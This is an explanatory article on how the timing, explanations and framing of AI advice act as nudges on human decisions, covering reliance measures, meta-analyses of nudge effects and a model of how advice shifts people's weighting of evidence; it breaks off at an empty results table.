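# Nudges in AI-assisted decisions: how explanations and delays change the weight people give to AI advice

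## What is a nudge when the adviser is an AI?

In AI-assisted decision making, an AI system gives advice and a person, who is free to reject it, makes the final decision. People now work this way in fields from healthcare to finance. A designer can present the same advice immediately or after a pause, with or without reasons, and before or after the person has thought about the question. These choices can change how often people follow the advice. Researchers call such design choices nudges, a term borrowed from behavioural economics.

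Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, studied nudges in AI-assisted decisions with a simple task. Online crowd workers, not doctors, each judged whether 30 patients had diabetes, with advice from an AI model that was 87% accurate. For each patient, they saw gender, age, history of heart disease, body mass index, blood glucose level and HbA1c level (a measure of average glucose over the past few months). If the model predicts diabetes, a person who knows nothing about the disease does best to agree. A person who notices that the HbA1c level is normal has a reason to hesitate, and whether they act on it may depend on when the prediction appeared and what came with it.

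### Nudges and choice architecture

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the word "nudge" with their 2008 book *Nudge*. They start from choice architecture, the background against which people choose, such as the order of the dishes in a cafeteria or a box that is already ticked on a form. A nudge is an element of that background that "alters people's behavior in a predictable way without forbidding any options", a phrase of Sunstein's quoted in *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging* (Ganapini, Fabiano and colleagues, 2023). *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026), a paper about steering AI agents instead of people, specifies that a nudge must be easy to avoid and must not remove options or noticeably change economic incentives. Banning or taxing unhealthy food is therefore not a nudge, but putting healthy food at eye level is. The paper's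 example of a strong nudge is automatic enrolment in American retirement plans, which raised participation among new hires from 49% to 86%.

Sunstein divides nudges by the kind of thinking they rely on. Some work through quick habits and emotions. People take the food that is easiest to reach, and a frightening picture on a cigarette packet puts them off smoking before they reason about it. Others, which Sunstein calls educative, prompt reflection, as a nutrition label does by listing calories and sodium. Ganapini and colleagues connect the two kinds to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast, automatic and mostly unconscious, and System 2, which is slow, deliberate and effortful.

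Li and colleagues treat the AI's help itself as the nudge. Their mathematical model assumes that this help changes how much weight a person gives to each fact about the patient. But a yes from a model that is right 87% of the time is also evidence about the patient, unlike the position of fruit in a cafeteria, which is no evidence about whether fruit is good for you. Even a perfectly rational judge would move towards the model's answer. The nudge in the strict sense is therefore how the yes is presented. If the same yes about the same patient moves people more when it is shown with the profile than when it is shown later, the difference is the effect of the nudge.

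Frey and Ethayarajh describe a looser definition of a nudge that economists also use. In the theory of Bayesian persuasion, a sender chooses in advance a rule for what information to reveal, and a receiver uses that information to update a belief and then acts. The sender's rule is the nudge. By this definition, a designer who hides the AI's answer and shows only its reasons is also nudging.

### Four ways to present the same advice

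Li and colleagues surveyed papers from four computing conferences between 2018 and 2021 and found three common forms of assistance. With an immediate recommendation, the person sees the AI's yes alongside the patient's profile, often with a confidence figure. With a delayed recommendation, the person first records a decision, then sees the yes and may revise. With explanation only, the screen highlights the two facts that most influenced the AI, perhaps glucose and HbA1c, and the person decides without ever seeing the yes.

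A fourth form is the plain wait. The person sees the profile, then sees the AI's "yes" after a pause, without having to commit to an answer in between. This form is useful mainly for comparison, because a delayed recommendation both gives people extra time and has them commit to an answer, while a plain wait only gives them the time.

People can go wrong with any of the four. Overreliance is following wrong advice, such as agreeing with the AI that a healthy patient has diabetes. Underreliance is rejecting right advice, such as deciding that a patient doesn't have diabetes when the AI rightly says they do. Over 30 patients, an AI with 87% accuracy is wrong about four times, so a person has about four chances to over-rely and 26 to under-rely. If a design makes people more sceptical, so that they follow the AI eight times in ten instead of nine whether or not it is right, overreliance falls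 but the person gets about two more patients wrong. Showing that a design changes reliance therefore doesn't show that it improves decisions.

Most explanations of overreliance involve two biases, anchoring and automation bias. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. A person who sees the AI's yes first may read the profile with diabetes already in mind, dwell on the high glucose reading and pass over the normal HbA1c. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without adequate checking; here the person barely reads the profile. Both biases lead to the same wrong yes, but they call for different remedies. Making people look at the evidence helps more against automation bias than against anchoring, because an anchored person already looks at the evidence, but with the AI's answer in mind.

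People can also anchor on their own answers, not just an AI's, which complicates the case for delay. Someone who answers first and records a no may cling to it when the AI correctly says yes. Li and colleagues note that a delayed recommendation may reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. Experiments on cognitive forcing functions, designs that interrupt quick acceptance and make a person think at the moment of decision, offer evidence on how large that increase is.

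### Timing as a way to select the kind of thinking

Ganapini and colleagues propose using these effects deliberately. In their framework, FASCAI (Fast and Slow Collaborative AI), the timing of the advice determines the kind of thinking the person does.

To prompt fast thinking, the AI shows its "yes" answer immediately, before the person can reach their own. The framework deliberately uses anchoring and automation bias, which other designers try to suppress, to make the person likely to agree. To prompt slow thinking, the AI waits until the person has made an initial decision before showing its own. This approach is based on studies in which people began to deliberate when they faced two contradictory answers. The delay therefore does little when the two answers agree, and if the person and the AI make the same mistake about a patient, nothing will prompt the person to reconsider.

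The third timing is meant to prompt metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. The person makes an initial decision, then sees the AI's confidence and track record and chooses whether to see its recommendation. To choose, the person has to consider how sure they are about this patient and whether help would be worth having.

A controller chooses among the three nudges based on the AI's confidence in its current recommendation and whether the AI or the human has done better on similar problems in the past. Two other outcomes involve no nudge, because either the human or the AI decides alone. The framework's table assigns the outcomes as follows.

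| AI's confidence | AI has the better record | Human has the better record |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Advice after a first decision | Human decides alone |
| Medium | Advice at once | Offer of advice after a first decision |
| High | AI decides alone | Advice after a first decision |

The allocation is meant to produce good decisions, keep people in control, and give them a chance to improve at the task. Ganapini and colleagues want the fast nudge used only when the person would probably do badly alone. When the AI has the better record but low confidence in the current case, they want the person to think slowly as a check, and they suggest disclosing the low confidence so that automation bias does not sway the final decision. They reserve the offer of advice for experts because it takes time and effort and works only for people who can judge their own ability.

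The paper is inconsistent about what happens when the AI is highly confident and has the better record. Its text assigns immediate advice to this situation but also describes the AI deciding alone in it. Its table lets the AI decide alone when confidence is high and assigns immediate advice to medium confidence. The difference matters a lot for the patient, because a person can reject a confident but wrong yes if the AI only advises, but can only watch if the AI decides alone.

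Ganapini and colleagues ran no experiment, and their first open question is whether AI nudges anchor people significantly at all. The fast nudge relies on this anchoring. The psychological theory behind nudges is also in doubt. *Nudgeability* (de Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel, 2021) examined what makes people susceptible to nudges, and *Nudgeability and beyond* (de Ridder, 2023) reports that the effects do not depend on the mode of thinking or on whether the nudge is transparent. They do depend on preferences, since a nudge does not get people to do what they do not want. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review from October 2026, concludes from this work that nudges still work but the theory meant to explain them has failed. Timing may therefore matter for AI advice even if FASCAI's explanation is wrong. Preferences probably offer little protection in the diabetes task. A diner may dislike fruit,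 but a person judging a patient wants only to be right, and has no prior preference for yes or no that would help them resist a bad recommendation.

### Where the label strains

A compulsory first decision fits the definition of a nudge poorly because it is not easy to avoid. Anyone who wants the AI's answer must first give their own, 30 times for 30 patients. That is closer to a requirement than to a nudge such as placing fruit at eye level. The same applies to FASCAI, where people can choose whether to see the advice, but only after the compulsory step, and to a lesser extent to a plain wait that nobody can skip.

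Calling a compulsory first decision a nudge stretches the word a good deal, though one can defend the label. The choice at issue is the diagnosis, and both diagnoses stay open, with no fine or reward attached to either. Frey and Ethayarajh also mention rational inattention, an economic theory in which people ignore information that takes too much effort to acquire, and a nudge is a change in that effort. A compulsory first decision fits this definition because it makes the AI's answer take more effort to get. But people can resent a requirement, or satisfy it carelessly by entering any answer that unlocks the advice, and neither problem arises with the layout of a cafeteria. Findings about ordinary nudges carry over to immediate recommendations and highlighted evidence more readily than to forced first answers.

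### How large nudge effects are in general

Those findings are disputed. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average of d = 0.43, where d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. If outcomes follow a bell curve, this puts the average person with the nudge ahead of about 67% of people without it.

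Journals publish successes more readily than failures, so the average of published results overstates the effect of nudges. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that combines several statistical models of this bias and gives more weight to those that predict the data best. The average fell to 0.04. The "no evidence" in the title means that, for nudges as a whole, the data fitted "no average effect" and "some average effect" about equally well. For nudges that provide information, theSort most similar to AI explanations and confidence figures, the corrected average was 0.00 and the evidence against an effect was strong. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, the corrected average was 0.12 and the evidence was inconclusive. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied within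 nearly every category, so some nudges may work even where the average is nil.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) develops that last point. In the Mertens data, 91% of the estimates are positive. The correction reaches an average near zero by assuming that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve, which implies many harmful nudges whose results nobody published. The data fit equally well with a lopsided pattern in which most nudges do almost nothing, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire. The reanalysis takes only the positive results, corrects them for selection, and estimates their average at 0.37, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.60). This answers a narrower question than the one Mertens and colleagues asked and cannot rule out the missing failures, but it does show that "nudges have no effect" is too strong a conclusion. The research blog Data Colada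 goes further and argues that such averages are often meaningless because they combine results that nobody can sensibly compare.

Broader reviews have not settled the question. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that Hu and colleagues (2025) combined 14 meta-analyses of nudges and found an average effect of 0.27, which dropped to about zero after a correction for the tendency of small studies to show large effects. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) covered incentives and training as well as nudges, and its average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction.

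The most useful comparison avoids much of this statistical argument because it includes both published and unpublished trials. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares all 126 randomised trials run by two of the largest government nudge units in the United States, covering 23 million people, with trials published in academic journals. In the journal trials, a nudge raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points on average. In the government trials, the average increase was 1.4 points, which is small but clearly not zero. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which the small size of many academic trials made worse, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

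Most experiments on AI advice are academic studies too, and some, like the diabetes experiment, have about 50 people per design, so a large effect from a single one deserves the same suspicion. They also need a different measure of success. Getting 1.4% more people to enrol in a programme achieves a government unit's aim, but getting people to agree with the AI on 1.4% more patients improves their diagnoses only if the AI was right about more than half of the patients on whom they changed their answer.

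## How is the weight given to AI advice measured, and what is the right weight?

To show that a nudge changes reliance, researchers need a number for how far people move towards the advice. They usually get it from a judge-advisor experiment, a design that psychologists first used to study advice between people. A participant, the judge, makes a first estimate, sees the advisor's estimate, and then gives a final estimate, which may be the same as the first. In studies of AI advice, the AI is the advisor. Weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

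weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a dispatcher expects a delivery to take 100 minutes, the AI estimates 140 and the dispatcher settles on 112, the dispatcher has moved 12 of the 40 minutes toward the AI's estimate, which is a weight of 0.30. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. The weight is negative if the person moves away from the advice and above 1 if they overshoot it, and researchers commonly set these values to 0 and 1, respectively. When the first estimate already equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, so the case drops out of the analysis. A mean weight doesn't show how individuals responded, because a mean of 0.30 could come from ten people who each moved 30% of the way, or from three who adopted the advice and seven who ignored it.

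Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used the measure to isolate the effect of a label. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph and gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the person's actual weight. People who thought the advice came from other participants gave it a weight of 0.30, and people who thought it came from an algorithm gave it 0.45. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged earlier participants' guesses. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people, also found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

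### The best weight for an estimate

Suppose that neither the dispatcher nor the AI tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are unrelated. The final estimate puts weight w on the AI and 1 − w on the dispatcher. Its error variance, the average squared miss, is then:

(1 − w)² × human error variance + w² × AI error variance

Raising w shrinks the dispatcher's contribution to the error and increases the AI's. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the point where the total is smallest:

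best w = human error variance / (human error variance + AI error variance)

If the dispatcher's errors have a standard deviation of 20 minutes and the AI's 10 minutes, the variances are 400 and 100, and the best weight is 400/500, or 0.8. The dispatcher should therefore have moved to 132 minutes, not 112. At a weight of 0.8, the final estimates have a standard deviation of about 8.9 minutes, lower than the AI's 10. At 0.30, it is about 14.3 minutes, which is better than the dispatcher's estimates without advice but worse than copying the AI.

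Logg and her co-authors compared actual weights with benchmarks of this kind. For advice from one randomly chosen participant, the best weight is 0.5, because judge and advisor are equally good on average. For an algorithm based on the estimates of 314 participants, they set the best weight at 1, because averaging cancels most individual errors (though not errors that everyone shares). The 671 people in their experiment gave the single participant a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34. Although they relied more on the algorithm than on the person, they underused it more, falling 0.66 short of the benchmark for the algorithm and 0.26 short for the person.

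Experts have good reason to give advice less weight, because the formula gives less weight to the AI when the human's own errors are small. But they can discount advice too much. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues gave national security professionals and laypeople the same advice on questions such as whether Britain would trigger its exit from the European Union by a certain date. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the laypeople's.

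The formula changes if the errors are related, for example because the dispatcher and the AI are both unaware of the same roadworks. One then subtracts the covariance of the two errors from each variance before dividing. With a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 0.5 × 20 × 10 = 100, the adjusted variances are 300 and 0, and the best weight rises from 0.8 to 1, so the dispatcher's estimate adds nothing useful to the AI's. Errors can also become related when people see the AI's answer before making their own estimate, since a person who anchors on that answer repeats part of its error.

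The right weight also probably varies from case to case. An AI whose estimates are usually off by 10 minutes may be off by an hour in a snowstorm, and a dispatcher who can see the snow should then mostly disregard the AI's estimate. An average weight close to 0.8 doesn't show whether the dispatcher makes that adjustment.

### Conflicts over a yes or no

A person deciding between diabetes and no diabetes can't choose an answer in between, so researchers count decisions instead of measuring distances. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two common measures. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer.

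Agreement with an AI's advice doesn't by itself show reliance, because people often reach the same answer on their own. If a person is right about 75% of patients unaided and an AI is right about 87%, with unrelated errors, they will agree on about 69% of patients even if the person never sees the AI's answers. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore count only cases where a person's first decision conflicts with the advice. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, do the same, because a person who starts and ends with the AI's answer may have relied on it or may just have kept their own view.

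A conflict between a person's first decision and the AI's can end in four ways. The table shows them with invented numbers for one person in the 30-patient diabetes task, where the AI is wrong about four patients. This person initially disagrees with the AI about ten patients.

| First decision | AI's advice | Final decision | Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct AI reliance | 4 |
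| Wrong | Right | Keeps first answer | Underreliance | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps first answer | Correct self-reliance | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Overreliance | 1 |

On the other 20 patients, the person and the AI agree from the start, and they are right on 18 and wrong on two. The agreement fraction is therefore 25/30, or 83%, which suggests much heavier reliance than the switch fraction of 50%. Schemmer and colleagues divide the conflicts by whether the advice is right. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who starts out wrong switches to right advice, here four times out of eight. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who starts out right rejects wrong advice, here one time out of two. This person switches half the time whether the advice is right or wrong, and so shows no sign of being able to tell the difference.

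Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 online participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%. Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference well within what chance could produce. They infer that the highlights did more than make people follow the AI more often, since that would have lowered self-reliance significantly. The inference is weak because the margin of error includes a fall in self-reliance as large as the gain in AI reliance.

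These measures require people to make a first decision before they see the advice, so any study that uses them must delay the recommendation. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that people in many real settings make no such first decision. When the recommendation is immediate, researchers can instead compare how often people agree with right advice and with wrong advice.

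### From agreement to accuracy

With two possible answers, a final decision is right in exactly two situations: the person agrees with right advice or rejects wrong advice. If p is the AI's accuracy, then:

accuracy = p × (agreement with right advice) + (1 − p) × (1 − agreement with wrong advice)

A nudge that makes people more sceptical might reduce their agreement with wrong advice from 70% to 50%, and their agreement with right advice from 95% to 88%. This would cut overreliance by 20 percentage points but increase underreliance by 7 points. Whether it improves decisions overall depends on how often the AI is right.

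| AI's accuracy | Final accuracy without the nudge | Final accuracy with the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 82.0% | 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 80.4% |
| 60% | 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 69.0% | 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 72.8% |

The same change in behaviour makes decisions worse with the better AI and better with the worse one. The nudge gains (1 − p) times the cut in wrong agreement and loses p times the cut in right agreement. It therefore helps only if:

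(cut in wrong agreement) / (cut in right agreement) > p / (1 − p)

Here the ratio on the left is 20/7, or about 2.9. The threshold on the right is 4 for an AI that is 80% accurate and 1.5 for one that is 60% accurate. At an accuracy of about 74%, the two sides are equal and the nudge neither helps nor hurts overall.

The threshold rises steeply with the AI's accuracy, from 6.7 for the diabetes model, which is 87% accurate, to 19 for an AI that is right 95% of the time. If people start out accepting 70% of wrong advice, a nudge can cut that by at most 70 points. With a 95% accurate AI, any nudge that lowers agreement with right advice by more than about 3.7 points must therefore do harm. A designer who wants people to question a very accurate system needs a nudge that barely reduces their agreement with right advice.

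*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) lists cognitive forcing functions among the designs that reduce overreliance on AI advice but increase underreliance. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate had both effects, whether its performance was high or low.

The rule also affects how to read experiments. Schemmer and colleagues' AI classified 86% of hotel reviews correctly, but they selected reviews so that participants saw right and wrong advice equally often. This gives more data on how people handle errors, but it sets the threshold at 1, whereas it would be about 6 in ordinary use of the same AI. A design that improves accuracy in such a test may therefore reduce it in practice. Inserting the AI's everyday accuracy into the identity assumes that people would treat the advice the same way if it were wrong less often. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that they wouldn't,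 because people tend to over-rely on highly capable systems and under-rely on weaker ones.

Accuracy can also rise without any improvement in judgement. If people cannot tell correct advice from wrong advice, they agree with both equally often, and Schoeffer and colleagues show that accuracy then rises linearly with agreement until it matches the AI's accuracy. In their hypothetical example, an AI is 70% accurate and people follow half of its advice at random, which makes them right 50% of the time. Two designs both raise their accuracy to 60%. With the first, people follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. With the second, they follow 90% and reject only correct advice. A researcher who measured only accuracy would rate the designs equally. The results in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) are similarly ambiguous. Explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by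 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). The paper warns against interpreting the gain as better detection of errors.

The break-even rule treats all mistakes as equally bad, but often they are not. If following wrong advice does five times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the threshold for an 80% accurate AI drops from 4 to 0.8, and the sceptical nudge in the example becomes worthwhile even though it lowers accuracy.

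### More than two options

With more than two options, people can reject a wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. Participants in von Felten and colleagues' experiment chose between a cold, influenza and dengue fever, so someone who rightly doubted the AI's diagnosis of dengue could still choose a cold when the patient had influenza. The second term of the identity must then be multiplied by the share of rejections that end in the right answer. If that share is one half, the sceptical nudge no longer helps even with the 60% accurate AI, and accuracy falls from 63.0% to 62.8%. The more options there are, and the less people know about them, the weaker the case is for making them doubt the AI.

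Some responses to advice fall between accepting and rejecting it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants chose from a grid of treatments that combined amounts of fluid with doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. When the advice was poor, some chose a treatment one step away from the AI's, which helped preserve the quality of their decisions. A simple count would record these choices as rejections, although the advice may have shaped them. Estimates raise a similar problem, because inaccurate advice can still be useful. If a delivery takes 150 minutes, the dispatcher who first estimates 100 gets closer by moving to the AI's 140. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) allows for this by checking whether following the advice would have improved the estimate, but for multiple-choice questions it treats all wrong answers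 as equally wrong.

### Better than what?

In the 30-patient example, the person would have been right about 20 patients alone and is right about 23 with advice, while the AI alone is right about 26. The advice helped, but the person with advice still did worse than the AI alone. Whether this counts as success depends on what else the clinic could do. A clinic that must leave the decision to a human should compare the result with the human alone, while a clinic that could automate the decision should also compare it with the AI alone. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the human and AI together beat both. Their own participants did not meet this standard, since their accuracy with advice was not significantly different from their accuracy without it. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes a more common definition, which involves neither comparison and requires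 only that people agree with the AI when it is right and disagree when it is wrong.

To beat an accurate AI, a person has to follow most of its advice. Schoeffer and colleagues show that when an AI is right 90% of the time, a person who follows less than 80% of its advice cannot do better than the AI alone. Someone who overrides 21 answers out of 100 can correct at most ten wrong ones, so at least 11 of the overrides replace a right answer with a wrong one. In small experiments, people can also beat the AI by luck. If an AI is right on seven of ten tasks and a person follows seven of its answers at random and overrides the other three, they have an 18% chance of beating it.

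Evaluating a nudge also requires comparing people's accuracy with the nudge to their accuracy when they get the same advice without it. In the worked case with the 80% accurate AI, people with the nudge reach 80.4%, slightly better than the AI, but they would have reached 82.0% without it.

### One word, several measures

Researchers do not agree on how to measure reliance on AI advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats switching and weight of advice as descriptions of what people do, and describes appropriate reliance as harder to measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance and found little consensus on how to do it. Sixteen experiments reported accuracy, ten reported relative AI reliance, nine reported relative self-reliance, eight reported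 the agreement fraction, and eight reported the switch fraction. In twenty, people made a decision before they saw the AI's recommendation, so there is less evidence about recommendations shown immediately. Most experiments also assumed a fixed correct answer, so they do not cover choices without one.

Researchers define "overreliance" in several ways. The traditional view, as Raees and Papangelis call it, counts every acceptance of wrong advice, even when the person had already made the same mistake. By that count, the person in the 30-patient example over-relies on three of four wrong recommendations, or 75%. Schemmer and colleagues' method excludes the two cases in which the person had already made the AI's mistake, which leaves one of two, or 50%. A third approach, the dominance view, includes "beneficial over-reliance", in which people correct their own mistake by following the AI. Schoeffer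 and colleagues define overreliance as agreeing with the AI more often than it is right. The person in the example agrees with the AI on 83% of patients and the AI is right on 87%, so by this definition the person slightly under-relies on it.

Ratios can mislead as well. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* divides the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice, counting only conflicts. In the worked case, the same kind of ratio, calculated from agreement rates, improves from 1.36 to 1.76 with the sceptical nudge, whatever the AI's accuracy. But the nudge lowers final accuracy when the AI is right 80% of the time. Many studies report only part of what the break-even rule requires. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 13 measured overreliance as such but only eight measured underreliance.

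## What does AI advice change in the way a person decides?

A switch fraction measures how often people switched to the AI's answer, but not how they reached that decision. The AI's "yes" may slant a person's reading of the patient's profile, or the person may read the profile as they would have without the AI and then let the "yes" outweigh that reading. Li and colleagues built a mathematical model of the slanted reading. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead models the AI's answer as an extra piece of evidence that people can weigh too heavily or too lightly.

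### Judgement without help

Li and colleagues start with a person who decides alone. Each fact about the patient becomes a number between 0 and 1. The person gives each fact a weight, positive if it points towards diabetes and negative if it points away. Multiplying each fact by its weight and adding up the results gives a score, which the logistic function turns into a probability:

probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

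The person answers "yes" if the probability is above 0.5. For example, suppose a patient is described by just two facts, with values 0.8 and 0.5, and the person gives them weights of 1 and −2. The score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.2, which gives a probability of 0.45, so the person answers "no".

Nobody can observe these weights, and they differ from person to person, so Li and colleagues estimated a bell curve in several dimensions that describes which combinations of weights are common. They fitted it to the decisions that 53 participants made without AI. The exact Bayesian answer was too hard to compute, so they used variational inference to find the bell curve closest to it.

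The model predicts a stranger's decision by averaging the probability over the distribution of weights. Suppose half of all people have the weights (1, −2) and the other half have (2, −1). The first half put the patient's probability at 0.45 and the second half put it at 0.75, so the average is 0.60 and the model predicts "yes". If the stranger then answers "no", the model discards the weights (2, −1), which would have led to "yes", and the probability falls to 0.45. The model can make this correction only if the person records a first decision.

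Li and colleagues tested the distribution on unaided decisions they had held out from the fitting, and it correctly predicted 67.3% of them. This modest accuracy matters because the model measures the AI's influence as a departure from unaided judgement. If the model is wrong about how someone would have decided alone, that error can look like an effect of the advice.

### How each form of help enters the model

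An immediate recommendation changes every weight:

new weight = old weight ± (AI's confidence × shift)

The sign is plus when the AI recommends "yes" and minus when it recommends "no". The confidence runs from 0.5 to 1. The shift is positive for someone who tends to trust the AI and negative for someone who tends to do the opposite of what it recommends. A person can have a different shift for each fact, but their shifts must be all positive or all negative.

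Suppose the AI says "yes" with a confidence of 0.9, and the person in the example has a shift of 0.5 on both weights. Each weight rises by 0.45, to 1.45 and −1.55. The score becomes 0.385 and the probability 0.60, so the person now answers "yes". With a shift of 0.1, the probability reaches 0.48 and the answer stays "no". Someone with a shift of 0.2 would follow the AI at a confidence of 0.9 but not at 0.7.

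This model is close to simply adding the AI's answer to the evidence. The new score equals the old score plus or minus the confidence times the sum of (shift × fact), so the advice moves the person's original score in the direction of the AI's answer. Unlike a fixed bonus for that answer, the size of the change depends on the patient's readings. Over 30 yes-or-no answers, a person who reweighs the facts and a person who adds a fixed bonus may be hard to tell apart.

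With a delayed recommendation, the model first discards weights inconsistent with the person's initial decision. It then applies one of two shifts, depending on whether the AI affirms or contradicts that decision. Confidence is not included because this group saw only the AI's answer. If the person in the example initially chose "no", an AI recommendation of "yes" with a contradicting shift of 0.5 raises the probability of "yes" to 0.61, and the person switches. If the AI recommends "no" and the affirming shift is 0.5, the probability falls to 0.30 and the person becomes surer of their decision. Because the two shifts are separate, the model can represent people who are influenced by the AI only when it agrees with them. The shifts can also be negative, so the model can represent someone who begins to doubt an answer because the AI agrees with it.

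When the AI gives only an explanation, there is no recommendation to push the score in either direction. Instead, the model splits the profile into the facts the AI has highlighted and the rest, calculates a probability from each part, and takes a weighted average. The weight on the highlighted part, called the attention parameter, ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how far the highlighting has redirected the person's attention. In the example, the first fact alone gives a probability of 0.69 and the second gives 0.27. If the AI highlights the first fact, the average passes 0.5 once the attention parameter exceeds about 0.55, and the person's decision changes from "no" to "yes".

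In this equation, facts that support each other don't raise the probability further. Two facts that each give a probability of 0.73 combine to give 0.88 in the unaided model, but in the explanation model their average is 0.73 however the person divides their attention. The explanation model also can't properly represent someone who ignores the highlighting. An even split of attention gives the right yes or no for a person with known weights, but it pulls the probability towards the middle, to 0.48 instead of 0.45 in the example.

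### From the cost of thinking to the weight of facts

In *Optimal nudging* (2020), the psychologists Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths introduced the idea of modelling a nudge as a change in the process of deciding. They assume that people think about as well as they can, given that thinking takes effort. Looking at a fact or imagining an outcome sharpens a person's beliefs, and the person keeps going until the next step is no longer worth the effort, then chooses. Formally, this is a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. Here the states are the person's beliefs and the actions are steps of thought, including stopping to choose.

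In this framework, a nudge changes how much effort the steps of a decision take. Highlighting the HbA1c level, for example, makes it easier to check than body mass index. The designer models the decision, lists the possible changes, states an aim, and has a computer search for the change that serves the aim best. Callaway and colleagues describe three possible aims: getting people to choose a particular option, helping them choose options that are better by their own standards, and helping them choose well with less effort. Getting people to follow an AI belongs under the first aim and improving their diagnoses under the second, so a designer using the framework has to say which of the two a nudge is for.

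Callaway and colleagues tested the method on 150 online participants with a game that represented the effort of thinking as points spent. Participants chose among six options whose payoffs depended on the colour of a ball drawn from a lottery machine. Some payoffs were hidden, and each cost between one and four points to uncover. In each round, the researchers reduced these costs by a total of six points. Participants earned an average of 89.66 points when an algorithm distributed the discounts, compared with 81.55 when they were distributed at random. With the algorithm, participants spent slightly less on uncovering payoffs (3.48 points instead of 3.99) and chose options that paid more (93.14 instead of 85.54).

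However, the algorithm had access to the hidden payoffs when it selected which ones to make cheap, and AI advisers lack that advantage. An AI that is wrong about 13% of patients will sometimes draw attention to the wrong fact, and the experiment doesn't show what happens then.

*Optimal nudging for cognitively bounded agents* (2023) later applied the framework to default options, suggestions and highlighting. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) reported results for the human participants in that work and compared them with AI agents. Making an option the default raised the share of people who chose it from 51% to 88%, and their earnings rose from 161 to 175 points. When the game suggested an option at random, people took it 35% of the time if the suggestion came before their first choice and 25% if it came afterwards, but their earnings hardly changed. A random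 suggestion contains no evidence about which option is best, so the ten-percentage-point gap is an effect of timing alone.

Highlighting a row affected where people looked first. They began with the highlighted row 94% of the time when it was the most informative, and still did 57% of the time when it wasn't.

Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out what a nudge communicates, since people may guess what the designer wants and respond to that. AI advice is mainly meant to communicate. Li and colleagues kept the idea that a nudge alters the decision process, but dropped the costs and the sequence of thoughts and let the advice change the weights directly. This made their model easy to fit to ordinary decisions, where researchers can't watch people pay to uncover facts, but unable to predict the effect of a design that nobody has tried. Researchers must estimate the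 shift in weights from people who have already received the advice, whereas Callaway and colleagues' framework can derive the effect of a new kind of highlighting in advance.

### How well the model predicts choices

Li and colleagues recruited 285 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the 202 who passed an attention check. Of these, 53 worked without AI, 50 received immediate recommendations, 53 received delayed ones, and 46 saw only explanations. Everyone first practised on five patients without AI and learned the correct answers. Each participant then judged 30 patients drawn at random from a pool of 500.

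For each person with AI help, the researchers fitted the shifts or the attention parameter to half of the decisions and predicted the other half. They did the same with four general-purpose prediction methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network. For immediate recommendations, they also tested an earlier model in which people weigh the expected benefits of accepting and rejecting advice. The table compares the new model with whichever other model scored best on each measure. Log loss penalises a model for giving a low probability to what the person chose. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave that choice a 50% probability would score 0.693.

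| Form of help | Choices predicted, new model | Choices predicted, best rival | Log loss, new model | Log loss, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
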